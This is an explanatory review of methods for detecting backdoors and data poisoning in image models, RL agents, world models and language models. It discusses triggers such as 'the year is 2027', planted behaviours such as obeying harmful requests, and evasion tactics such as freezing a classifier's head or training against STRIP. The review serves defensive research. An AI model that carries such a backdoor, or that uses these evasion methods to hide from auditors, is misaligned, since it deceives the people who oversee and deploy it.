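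Some of STARLA's failures also involved altered observations. When the agent departed from a spliced episode during the final check, Zolfagharian and colleagues replaced its observation with the one recorded in that episode. They argue that the two observations were usually very similar and that real sensors are noisy anyway. Still, a few of these episodes might never occur if the agent observed its true surroundings.

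STARLA may be more useful for explaining failures than for counting them. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees on its results and obtained simple rules. One rule describes a cart near the right-hand edge of its track with the pole leaning so heavily to the right that the agent can keep it from falling only by driving off the track. A developer could use such a rule to fix the agent, for example by retraining it to correct the lean earlier.

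All three searches need a record of failures or episodes from training, so they suit developers who test their own agents. A dishonest supplier could remove the triggered episodes from the record. Even an unaltered record would not help if the trigger lay outside the starting points or configurations that the tester was prepared to try.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A tester who sees no failures in thousands of cases may still want to know what will happen in millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from near misses. A language model that refuses a harmful request once might comply if asked 10,000 times. The paper calls the probability of a bad answer to a given query its elicitation probability, p. A tester can measure p by sampling many answers or, if the bad answer is a specific piece of text, calculate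 it directly from the model's output probabilities.

They convert each p into a score that is higher for riskier queries:

ψ = −log(−log p)

S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that in the upper tail, log S falls in a straight line as the score rises:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a < 0

This is called the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the three shapes that extreme value theory predicts for the tails of many distributions. The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores. One query in n exceeds the score Q(n) at which S = 1/n, so

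Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and the corresponding probability is p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. The scores at these two points are −2.63 and −2.22. The line through them has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and extending it gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

| One query in | Score exceeded | Probability of a bad answer |
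|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The riskiest of the 1,000 queries would almost always get a safe answer, but the tester should expect a million queries to include one that gets a bad answer about once in every 15 times it is asked.

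Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The figure was 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how likely models were to choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods, according to *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the paper.

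The method did worse in a later test on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used prompts marked as toxic in a dataset of chatbot conversations and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompts was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the forecast assumes the tail stays straight well beyond the highest score in the sample, and that the sample includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If a dangerous kind of input is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other inputs.

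Their remedy is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test sample and a much larger "deployment" set, forecast the highest scores in the larger set from the smaller one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. To avoid making the model riskier just to match a forecast, they apply only corrections that lower a score.

They tried this on a language model that has to keep a password secret, and on a reinforcement-learning agent that has to cross a grid with rare traps. For the agent, the score was its expected regret, or how far its return falls short of the best possible. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for the language model and 14 for the agent. Ordinary training to increase the agent's return reduced the error by about as much, so the benefit for policies is less clear. (When they also corrected the forecasts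 afterwards, their method did better, by a factor of 52 compared with 26.)

### Why a trigger need not lie on the line

A backdoor is an extreme case of a kind of input missing from the sample. Suppose the model in the worked example has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one query in a million and produces a bad answer 99% of the time. A sample of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not contain the trigger, so the ten highest scores and the fitted line would not change. For the one-in-a-million query, the line predicts a 6.5% chance of a bad answer. It predicts a 99% chance, which is a score of 4.6, for only one query in about 7 × 10¹⁹.

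Testing more queries would not help until the sample included the trigger or something close to it. Near matches to a learned trigger could raise a few scores in a large sample, but near matches to a hard-coded backdoor's trigger would not. Schwarzer and Niekum's training would not help either if the trigger were missing from both parts of the split. An attacker can choose when to use the trigger, so past queries don't show how often it will appear.

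Importance sampling can do better than extrapolation if the tester can find the dangerous inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared the two on small language models. Searching for inputs that produced a rare output gave better estimates than extrapolating from the models' internal scores, and both beat random sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the answers rather than the inputs. It steers a model towards harmful answers, then corrects for the steering to estimate how often the original model would give them. For a backdoored model, this could give an accurate estimate for each query in the test and still miss the danger, because the probability of a harmful answer is low without the trigger.

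*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton thinks methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases than methods that use only its outputs. A tester in 2026 who had only the outputs would have to think of faking the date to see the behaviour change.

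## Do poisoned image models and world models behave differently on clean inputs?

There is better evidence that poisoning leaves traces when the trigger is absent for image models than for policies, because researchers have compared hundreds of poisoned and clean image models, and in one case thousands. This work usually starts from two 2019 methods, Neural Cleanse and STRIP.

### Neural Cleanse and STRIP

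Neural Cleanse searches, for each class in turn, for the smallest change that makes the model assign any clean image to that class. The size of a change is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. Making a clean model classify every picture as an aeroplane normally takes a large change, but a small patch is enough if "aeroplane" is the target of a backdoor.

The tester then checks whether the smallest of these changes is an outlier. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the score as

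anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median distance from the median, as in PolicyCleanse. Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 30, 85, 88, 92, 95, 97, 100, 103, 105 and 110. The median is 96 and the MAD is 7.5, so the index is 66 / 11.1, or 5.9. An index above 2 counts as a backdoor, with 95% confidence according to *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021).

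That confidence level is misleading because it applies to one class, and the model has ten. If the sizes for a clean model followed a bell curve, each would have a 2.3% chance of falling at least two standard deviations below the centre, but the chance that at least one of ten did so would be about 21%. Some classes are also naturally easy to reach. If the smallest size in the example were 70 instead of 30, the index would still be 2.3. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes such a case, where the reconstructed "trigger" made the model predict "aeroplane" because it looked like an actual aeroplane. The search can also get stuck and miss a real patch.

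Faint triggers cause the opposite problem. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a poisoned ten-class model had a highest index of 0.81, while a clean one had 1.32. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), Yu, Yin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse against many kinds of attack. It caught all 20 poisoned models that read handwritten digits, with no false alarms, but on three harder datasets it caught 53 to 61% of poisoned models and wrongly flagged 13 to 18% of clean ones. One large model took more than 24 hours to check.

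Later methods of the same kind outperform Neural Cleanse. One is K-Arm, according to *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025). K-Arm also searches for a small trigger, but it raises an alarm when the trigger is smaller than a fixed size.

STRIP, which Guo and Huang compared with PolicyGuard, judges a single input instead of a whole model. After blending the input with several clean images, it measures how uncertain the model's predictions are, using entropy:

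H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

If the model gives a blend probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four classes, the entropy is 1.85 bits. If it gives 0.98 to one class and 0.02 to another, the entropy is 0.14 bits. An input whose blends have unusually low entropy is suspect, because blending should make the model less certain unless a trigger still determines its prediction.

Some triggers do not survive STRIP's blending. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) adapted STRIP to a controller by comparing the actions the controller chose for eight blends of each observation. The AUC was 1.00 for a red patch, but only 0.72 for faint noise spread over the whole image. Comparing the network's internal encodings of the blends instead raised the AUC for the noise to 1.00 and took much less computation. Access to internals has also improved on other behavioural tests. However, an attacker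 who trained against the improved version of STRIP reduced its detection to chance.

### Counting an object detector's guesses

An object detector draws a box round each object in a picture and names its class. It first proposes many candidate boxes, often several around the same object, and then removes the overlapping duplicates, which is called non-maximum suppression (NMS). Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* that poisoning changes the mix of classes among the candidates, even when the images contain no trigger. Their test, DistScan, runs the detector on clean images and calculates each class's share of the candidates, leaving out those with a confidence below 0.0005.

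The shares also differ between classes in a clean detector, because some classes are much more common in the training data. DistScan corrects for this by comparing the detector's shares with each class's share of the labelled objects in the training data. It measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Polynomaly also uses. The table gives a hypothetical example.

| | Cars | People | Bicycles | Divergence from training shares | Divergence from equal shares |
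|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 70% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Clean detector | 66% | 22% | 12% | 0.001 | 0.059 |
| Poisoned detector | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.035 | 0.017 |

The poisoned detector predicts too many bicycles relative to their share of the training data. If the test instead compared predictions with equal shares for every class, the clean detector would look more suspicious.

The test images can also be unbalanced. For Faster R-CNN, a detector that classifies one region of the image at a time, Wang and colleagues used pictures cropped to a single object, ten per class, all resized to the same size. For YOLOv5, which processes the whole image at once, randomly chosen full images worked about as well as balanced ones.

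Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on 216 poisoned and 72 clean detectors in twelve combinations of attack, dataset and architecture. The AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. In the worst cases DistScan missed 3 of 18 poisoned detectors, and it raised one false alarm. The AUROC averaged 0.87 in a further 18 combinations with other attacks and architectures.

DistScan needs clean images (200 or 800 crops for Faster R-CNN), the class counts of the training data, and access to the candidate boxes, but it doesn't need a clean detector for comparison. A dishonest supplier could misreport the class counts to match what the poisoned detector predicts. The tester also needs an alarm threshold. Wang and colleagues used whichever threshold gave the highest accuracy on the detectors they were testing, though they also describe a way to set it from clean models alone. With only 18 clean detectors in each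 combination, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%.

Accuracy for Faster R-CNN depends heavily on the settings. On one dataset, raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced accuracy from 95% to 68%. On the other, using full images instead of crops reduced accuracy against one attack from 97% to 56%, barely better than guessing. A likely reason is that an accurate detector's confident predictions on balanced crops are balanced regardless of the training data. The shares in the training data would then show up mainly in the low-confidence candidates that a higher cut-off removes. A defender without a collection of poisoned detectors could not tell which settings work for a new architecture.

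These attacks were also severe, because Wang and colleagues kept only poisoned detectors that failed almost completely when the trigger was present. A backdoor that hid only one kind of object might shift the class shares much less.

### Feeding random features to the final layer

An image classifier has a backbone, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a head, usually the last layer, which turns the features into class probabilities. Yu and colleagues' method, HTell, feeds random features directly to the head and averages each class's probability across these inputs. In an unbiased ten-class model, every average would be 0.1. If one class averaged 0.4, HTell would probably flag the model and identify that class as the attacker's target.

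The reason this can work is easiest to see in a head with a single layer, which gives class k the score

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where h is the list of features, w_k is the class's list of weights and b_k is a constant. The trigger has to change the features of any image enough for the target class to get the highest score. Training can achieve this partly by increasing the target's weights or its constant, and either change also tends to favour the target on random features. If each feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average score for a class is half the sum of its weights plus b_k. For networks whose features can be negative, HTell uses bell-shaped noise centred on zero. The average score is then just b_k, but larger weights make the score vary more, so the class more often gets an extreme probability.

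HTell falls between behavioural tests and tests of a network's internals. The tester doesn't read any weights but must insert numbers in the middle of the network, which an outside user of a deployed model cannot do.

Yu and colleagues tested HTell on 4,850 poisoned and 426 clean models that they had not used to set it up. It detected 99.0% of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged nine (2.1%) of the clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per model and needed no images. But they needed 85 clean and 485 poisoned models to choose the type of noise, the score and the threshold for each architecture. HTell detected 97% of poisoned EfficientNet models with the right type of noise, but only 63% with the type that suits other networks.

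Most of the poisoned models had a trigger in 10% of their training images, which is a high rate. When Yu and colleagues reduced this to 1% in a separate test, HTell detected 43 of 48 models, compared with 48 of 48 at 10%. They did not test rates near the 0.025% that was enough for TrojDRL. HTell also does not correct for unbalanced training data, so a clean model trained on far more images of one class than of the others might look poisoned.

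The simplest way to evade HTell is to train a clean model first, freeze its head and then plant the backdoor in the backbone alone. Against this attack, HTell detected only 11% of poisoned models on one dataset and 5% on another. Moving the random features one block earlier in the network raised the detection rates to 92% and 89%, though an attacker could presumably freeze that block too.

A backdoor whose trigger shifts every class to a different one does not necessarily favour any single class. For these backdoors, Yu and colleagues compare the whole set of averages with those of known clean models. They also tried random features on policies and object detectors and found visible differences between poisoned and clean ones, but they report no detection rates.

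### Mystery shopping for semantic backdoors

A semantic backdoor responds to a kind of natural image instead of an added pattern. For example, an attacker might train a classifier of animals and vehicles to label all images of fruit and vegetables "horse". The classifier works normally on animals and vehicles, and there is no small patch for Neural Cleanse or K-Arm to find.

Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer. It gives a company that trains models a dataset and exact training instructions, then checks whether the returned model contains such a backdoor. Because the authority knows the data and the instructions, it can train its own reference models, 14 clean and 14 poisoned with backdoors it chooses.

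The authority compares two models by giving both the same images. For each image, it calculates the cosine distance between the models' lists of class scores, which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction. It uses the standard deviation of these distances over all the images as the distance between the models. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models, and the authority uses its reference models to choose the threshold.

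Berta and colleagues report Youden's J, which is the TPR minus the FPR, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested each of the 28 models with a threshold chosen from the other 27. The table shows J for four datasets and four sets of images. Two sets are the model's ordinary training and test images. The adversarial images are test images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The authority generates the inverted images from the suspect model, which must confidently assign each one to a class but represent it differently from that class's normal images.

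| Dataset | Test images | Training images | Adversarial images | Inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Imagenette (ten varied classes) | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds) | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| VGGFace2 (100 people's faces) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

A J of 0.86 means that 26 of the 28 models were classified correctly. On the first two datasets, K-Arm scored at most 0.36 and SCALE-UP at most 0.50. Berta and colleagues had adapted SCALE-UP, a method related to STRIP, to judge whole models.

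When the authority asked for adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to fool it, J on ordinary test images rose to 1.00 for both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, though on Imagenette this was for the milder of two versions. These test images contain no backdoor inputs, so this is direct evidence that poisoning leaves a trace even without the trigger. It is also stronger evidence than a comparison with a single clean model, because the trace was larger than the differences among 14 clean models trained from different random starting points. With 28 models, however, even a perfect result is compatible with a true J as low as 0.80.

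Traces of poisoning are easier to hide on ordinary images. Berta and colleagues also trained poisoned models to imitate a clean model's scores on clean images. On a mixture of these and other models, J was 0.48 with test images and 0.72 with inverted ones, even with 180 reference models. Inverted images work better here because they reveal the hidden behaviour. For the model that called fruit and vegetables "horse", some of the images generated for "horse" looked like fruit.

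No single set of images worked best on every dataset, and inverted images were nearly useless for faces, so the authority would first have to test several options on its own reference models. Berta and colleagues estimate that the whole method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model. It can't be used on a model trained on the supplier's private data, because the authority could not train the reference models. It also detects any departure from the training instructions, so a company that cut the training short to save money might look like one that had planted a backdoor.

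Berta and colleagues also found that, in many of their poisoned models, the target class attracted unfamiliar images that had nothing to do with the backdoor. This fits HTell's results, and both findings suggest that poisoning can make the target class a default for strange inputs. But some classes in clean models attracted many unfamiliar images too, so this sign alone would be weak evidence of poisoning.

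### World models that pass for clean

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to actions. A controller can use these predictions to plan, or to practise without acting in the real environment. Riaño and colleagues studied an attacker who poisons only the world model. The buyer downloads this model and trains or runs their own controller on clean data. The trigger then makes the controller take the action the attacker chose.

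Riaño and colleagues checked four poisoned world models and seven clean ones on clean data, each from a separate training run. The table gives the median for each group, with the range of the middle half in brackets. The errors are in thousandths. The last row measures the mismatch between the state the model predicted and the state it inferred after receiving the next observation.

| Measure (lower is better) | Four poisoned models | Seven clean models |
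|---|---|---|
| Error in reconstructing an image | 1.026 (0.896–1.789) | 0.865 (0.764–0.945) |
| Error in predicting one step ahead | 2.258 (1.963–3.644) | 2.010 (1.781–2.166) |
| Mismatch between predicted and inferred state | 19.36 (17.31–25.15) | 17.24 (15.76–18.28) |

Three of the four poisoned models were within the range of the clean ones on every measure, and the fourth was a clear outlier. Riaño and colleagues list five measures, but two of them are errors already on the list, converted to a logarithmic scale, so only three are distinct.

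The poisoned median is worse in every row and lies outside the middle half of the clean models. Poisoning may well have had an effect, but it is hard to see in a single model because clean models' errors also vary with their random starting weights and the order of their training data. For reconstruction, the middle half of the clean models spans 0.181, which for a bell curve means a standard deviation of 0.134. The medians differ by 0.161, or 1.2 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves with that spread, a detector based on this error would have an AUROC of about 0.80. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, it would catch about a third of the poisoned ones.

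It would help to have a paired clean reference, a clean model with the same starting weights and the same order of data as the suspect. Much of the random variation would then affect both models equally and cancel out when the tester subtracts one error from the other. Without pairing, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.134 = 0.19, which is larger than the effect of 0.161. If the errors of paired models had a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation would be only 0.06, well below the effect. Riaño and colleagues report a similar problem with longer predictions. Their poisoned model drifted slightly further than a clean one over seven steps, but without a paired reference the gap was too small to distinguish from the effect of a new random start. A buyer is unlikely to have a paired reference, since only the attacker knows how the training began.

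Comparing four poisoned models with seven clean ones can prove very little in either direction. If three of the four poisoned models pass, the 95% confidence interval for the share that would pass in general runs from 19% to 99%. The outlier is also weak evidence, because even if poisoning had no effect, there would be a 36% chance (4 in 11) that the worst of the eleven models was a poisoned one. Seven clean models are too few to define what is normal, since an eighth would have a one in eight chance of being worse than all of them on any given measure. A real attacker could also train several poisoned models and release only one that looked normal.

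Performance at the task can be more revealing. Riaño and colleagues trained controllers to make a simulated four-legged robot walk. Without the trigger, controllers that used poisoned world models had an average return of 519, compared with 697 for those that used clean ones. The standard deviation for the clean ones was 30, so the gap is much larger than ordinary variation. But for a two-legged walker, the average return was 961 with poisoned models and 958 with clean ones.

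Riaño and colleagues searched for the trigger by looking for a small change to the observations that would make the world model encode them all in nearly the same way. The scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 for poisoned models and from 0.28 to 0.95 for clean ones, so no threshold could reliably separate the two here either.

These results show that general quality checks can miss a poisoned world model, but a more specific test might still detect the poisoning. Reconstruction error reduces a model's behaviour to one average, whereas Berta and colleagues compared models image by image and class by class. A similar comparison of world models would need a pool of clean world models trained on the same data, and Riaño and colleagues expect the largest ones to become too expensive for most users to train even once.

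## Do poisoned language models show it in what they write?

Few buyers could afford to train clean versions of a large language model for comparison, so tests for poisoned language models usually have to work without them. These tests also have to cover far more possible attacks. A Breakout policy has four actions and an image classifier may have ten classes, but a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases and 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, any of which could be a trigger.

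The trigger need not be a phrase. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks triggered by a sentence's style or grammatical structure. The planted behaviours include obeying harmful requests, writing exploitable code, and slanting the sentiment of an answer. A slant is particularly hard to detect because a clean model might have given the same answer. According to *BackFlush* (2026), earlier detectors are mostly designed for narrow kinds of trigger, such as hate-speech terms, and do not generalise to planted misinformation.

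### About 800 models with known backdoors

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to test whether an auditor who knows only which behaviour to look for can recover a trigger from a model's weights and outputs. They fine-tuned six language models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to make about 800 backdoored versions. Each version had one of four planted behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages "safe" when used as a content filter, answering in a strongly negative tone, or writing negatively about Elon Musk.

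The word "pls" triggered some versions. Others responded to the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, or a prompt in Gen-Z slang. Any prompt about Musk would set off the attack on him, whatever its wording. In most versions, 10% of the training examples were poisoned. The rest included untriggered prompts with normal answers, which taught the model to show the planted behaviour only when triggered. For every configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

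The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the strongest backdoor of each kind worked. The figures in brackets are for the same poisoned model without the trigger.

| Planted behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labels harmful messages safe | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
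| Negative tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Negative about one person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

Some of the backdoors hardly worked. The one meant to produce a negative tone, for example, had little effect on the 7B and 70B models, so there was little for a detector to find in them.

### Finding a trigger or finding a jailbreak

The most successful search was the token look-up described earlier, which ranks candidate strings by how often they set off the feared behaviour. Trying about 24,000 candidates on about 150 prompts each takes some 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. By chance, it would come first about once in 24,000 tests. An effective trigger therefore often stands out by its effect on the output, so an auditor whose list included it would have a good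 chance of noticing it.

But Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list, so the experiment tested whether an auditor could recognise it, not whether they could find it. The difference is modest for a one-token trigger, since a random 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would include it 48% of the time, and an auditor with twice the computing power could try all 50,000. For a five-token trigger, trying every possible phrase on 150 prompts would mean generating about 5 × 10²⁵ answers.

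Backdoored models often respond to a wider range of triggers than the attacker intended, which makes the search easier. An 8B model trained with names for Joe Biden as the trigger also obeyed harmful requests, up to 97% of the time, when the prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. An auditor who tried a few politicians' names would have found this backdoor without guessing Biden. When the trigger is a meaningless phrase, there are no obviously related phrases to try.

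Even when the trigger is on the list, the look-up fails if many other strings have the same effect. In the 8B model trained to obey harmful requests, the median candidate worked 53% of the time. In the 4B content filter, 97% of random candidates got a harmful message labelled "safe", so the trigger's first place did not help identify it. That model may have learned to respond to any odd word in the right position, since the strongest backdoor of this kind in the 4B model worked on only 1% of prompts with nothing added. If so, testing a few random words would expose the backdoor without identifying the trigger.

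Hughes and colleagues slightly overstate the look-up's success when they claim that it recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. The 7B content filter's trigger ranked only 23rd, although the strongest backdoor of that kind worked on every test prompt. The claim holds only if "effective" means clearly more effective than random words.

They also tried searches that use the model's gradients. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a suffix of five tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of these searches recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to obey harmful requests whether or not anyone has poisoned it. The search optimises only for the opening words, so it doesn't favour the trigger over any other string that produces them. Neural Cleanse has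 a similar problem when it reconstructs a picture of an aeroplane instead of a planted patch.

Hughes and colleagues distinguished triggers from jailbreaks more successfully when they examined the network's internals. They measured how strongly the input and the weights jointly affect the model's internal signal for refusal, and how much each candidate string weakened that effect. Planted triggers generally weakened it more than jailbreaks did, so applying a cut-off removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers. But they give the cut-off as 0.70 in their methods and 0.80 in their results, so it is unclear how well a value chosen in advance would work.

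The attack on Musk is the hardest to find by adding strings to prompts, and Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in the benchmark. But an auditor who asked about him would soon notice. Even the weakest version, in the 12B model, worked 55% of the time, so five independent questions would all fail to trigger it only 2% of the time. An auditor could feasibly ask five questions about each of 1,000 public figures. The answers would be hard to judge, though, because a clean model also writes more critically about some people than about others.

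### Side effects of poisoning

An auditor who cannot find the trigger might still notice other changes in the model. Hughes and colleagues compared their poisoned models with matched clean controls on four standard tests. Scores on the three tests of reasoning and common sense stayed within about 2.5% of the controls'. Scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to 10%. They fell in models trained to obey harmful requests and rose in those trained to write negatively.

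An abnormal TruthfulQA score may flag tampering, but an auditor would struggle to tell what score is normal. Poisoning shifts the score relative to a clean model with the same fine-tuning, and the auditor doesn't have that model. If the auditor compared the suspect model with the public model it started from, the difference would reflect ordinary fine-tuning as well as any poisoning. The auditor also can't just look for low scores, because some backdoors raise them.

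Susceptibility to jailbreaks is easier to measure because it does not require a reference model. Hughes and colleagues call a broadly jailbreakable model anomalous in itself. But a rule that flagged models for obeying more than 20% of harmful requests without the trigger would catch only two of the six models with the strongest backdoors for obeying such requests, the 8B and 12B ones. The four it would miss include the 7B and 70B models, which obeyed 1% and 0% of harmful requests without the trigger, although their backdoors worked on 64% and 40% of triggered prompts.

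A test for weak refusal would probably flag some clean models as well. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data undid a model's safety training. A weak tendency to refuse is a good reason not to deploy a model, but careless training could explain it just as well as poisoning.

Hughes and colleagues do not report an AUROC or a false positive rate for either side effect. They trained enough clean controls to estimate both, so researchers could use the benchmark to answer this question in future. The evidence so far shows that poisoning sometimes has side effects, but it does not establish a test that separates poisoned models from clean ones.

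### Feeding a model its own output

A poisoned model may also reveal its training data if someone lets it write for long enough. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and feed each answer back to the model as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. Each step is a separate query with no memory of earlier ones, and the tester needs only the text of the answers.

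They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six poisoned models and on the clean versions. For comparison, they also sent each prompt to the poisoned models ten times without feeding anything back. The table shows how many of the 20 prompts raised an alarm.

| Model | Poisoned, with feedback | Clean, with feedback | Poisoned, same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 (3B) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
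| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral (7B) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Feedback exposed far more than repetition, which worked only when a user told Mistral they had lost their credentials. Hasan and Hossain report that their method detected five of the six models with a precision of 92%, meaning 23 of its 25 alarms came from poisoned models. But they calculated that precision over individual prompts. If one alarm flags a whole model, the method flagged five poisoned models and one clean one, a precision of 83%.

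The detection in Llama is doubtful too. Both false alarms came from a keyword check for mentions of surveillance. In one, the clean model listed surveillance cameras among the uses of AI, and in the other it invented a science-fiction story. The only alarm from the poisoned Llama was also in the surveillance category and came from its answer to "What is AI?", so it may be another false match. The result for Phi-4 is also uncertain, because 20 independent prompts would all fail 36% of the time if each had a 5% chance of success.

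Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms, kept all five detections and cut the number of queries by 60%. Hasan and Hossain recommend this limit, but they chose it after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other models.

Their explanation of how the method works is more worrying for its use in practice. When the model receives its own answer as a prompt, it starts to produce what a user would write. In one conversation that began with a question about Python, Mistral produced general offers of help for several steps, then a request for database credentials at step 8. The request resembled the trigger prompts in its training, and it activated the backdoor when it was fed back in at step 9.

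Trigger prompts made up 80% of the training examples, so a model that imitates its users will very often imitate an attacker. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1 to 3% and acknowledge that their method could be much weaker at those rates. If the success rate per prompt fell in proportion to the share of trigger prompts, Qwen's 50% would drop to about 0.6% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 20 prompts would catch it only 12% of the time. The fall might be less steep, because one category, data breach, had only 19 of the 2,000 training examples and still accounted for 3 of the 23 detections. However, the many similar examples about stolen credentials may have steered the conversations towards that category.

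The planted outputs were also easy to recognise, because each was an explicit label for a type of attack. A keyword check would not work for a backdoor that slants an answer. Hughes and colleagues describe a related method, by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), that extracts memorised poisoned examples from a model. This method assumes a fixed trigger phrase at the start of the prompt, so a trigger that varies or changes position could defeat it.

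Other methods look for the planted response instead of the trigger. Hasan and Hossain describe one called BAIT. A model trained to give a fixed response learns to continue it from its first few words, even without the trigger, so BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a possible response and follows the most probable continuations across a range of harmless prompts. If a poisoned model gives each of the next ten tokens a probability of 0.9, it will complete the whole sequence 35% of the time, compared with once in 10 billion attempts at a probability of 0.1 per token.

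BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on 153 language models, compared with about 0.61 for other methods. This is good evidence that a poisoned language model's output shows signs of the poisoning even without the trigger, at least when the planted behaviour is a fixed response. BAIT needs the output probabilities as well as the text, and it would probably find little in a model poisoned to answer in a negative tone, because the words differ from one answer to the next.

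ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a second backdoor. The tester writes a prompt with many normal examples and a few in which a new trigger leads to the suspected behaviour. A clean model tends to follow the normal examples, but a poisoned one readily copies the few with the trigger, apparently because it already links some trigger to that behaviour. Hasan and Hossain report near-perfect accuracy for ICLScan with only 10 to 20 queries. However, the tester has to know what type of behaviour the attacker planted.

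Once a trigger has appeared in the input, a model's explanation of its answer may help reveal the poisoning. Hasan and Hossain cite an experiment by Ge and colleagues (2025) in which poisoned models explained their answers. The explanations for triggered inputs were often illogical, and about 17% gave the trigger word as the reason for the answer. Chain-of-Scrutiny, another detection method, prompts the model to reason step by step and checks whether the reasoning fits the answer. It caught 79 to 95% of triggered cases, but its false positive rate reached 60% on mathematical questions, where even a clean model can easily reason badly.

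### What a known trigger makes possible

The evidence can be far stronger if the tester knows the trigger. Bouaziz and colleagues consider a dataset owner who wants to find out whether someone has trained a language model on the data. Before publishing it, the owner chooses a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and poisons the data so that a model trained on it learns to link the two.

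The owner constructs texts that would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would. The secret itself never appears in the data. The owner creates these texts by maximising the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which measures how closely their directions agree. In the experiments, fewer than 0.005% of the training tokens had to come from such texts.

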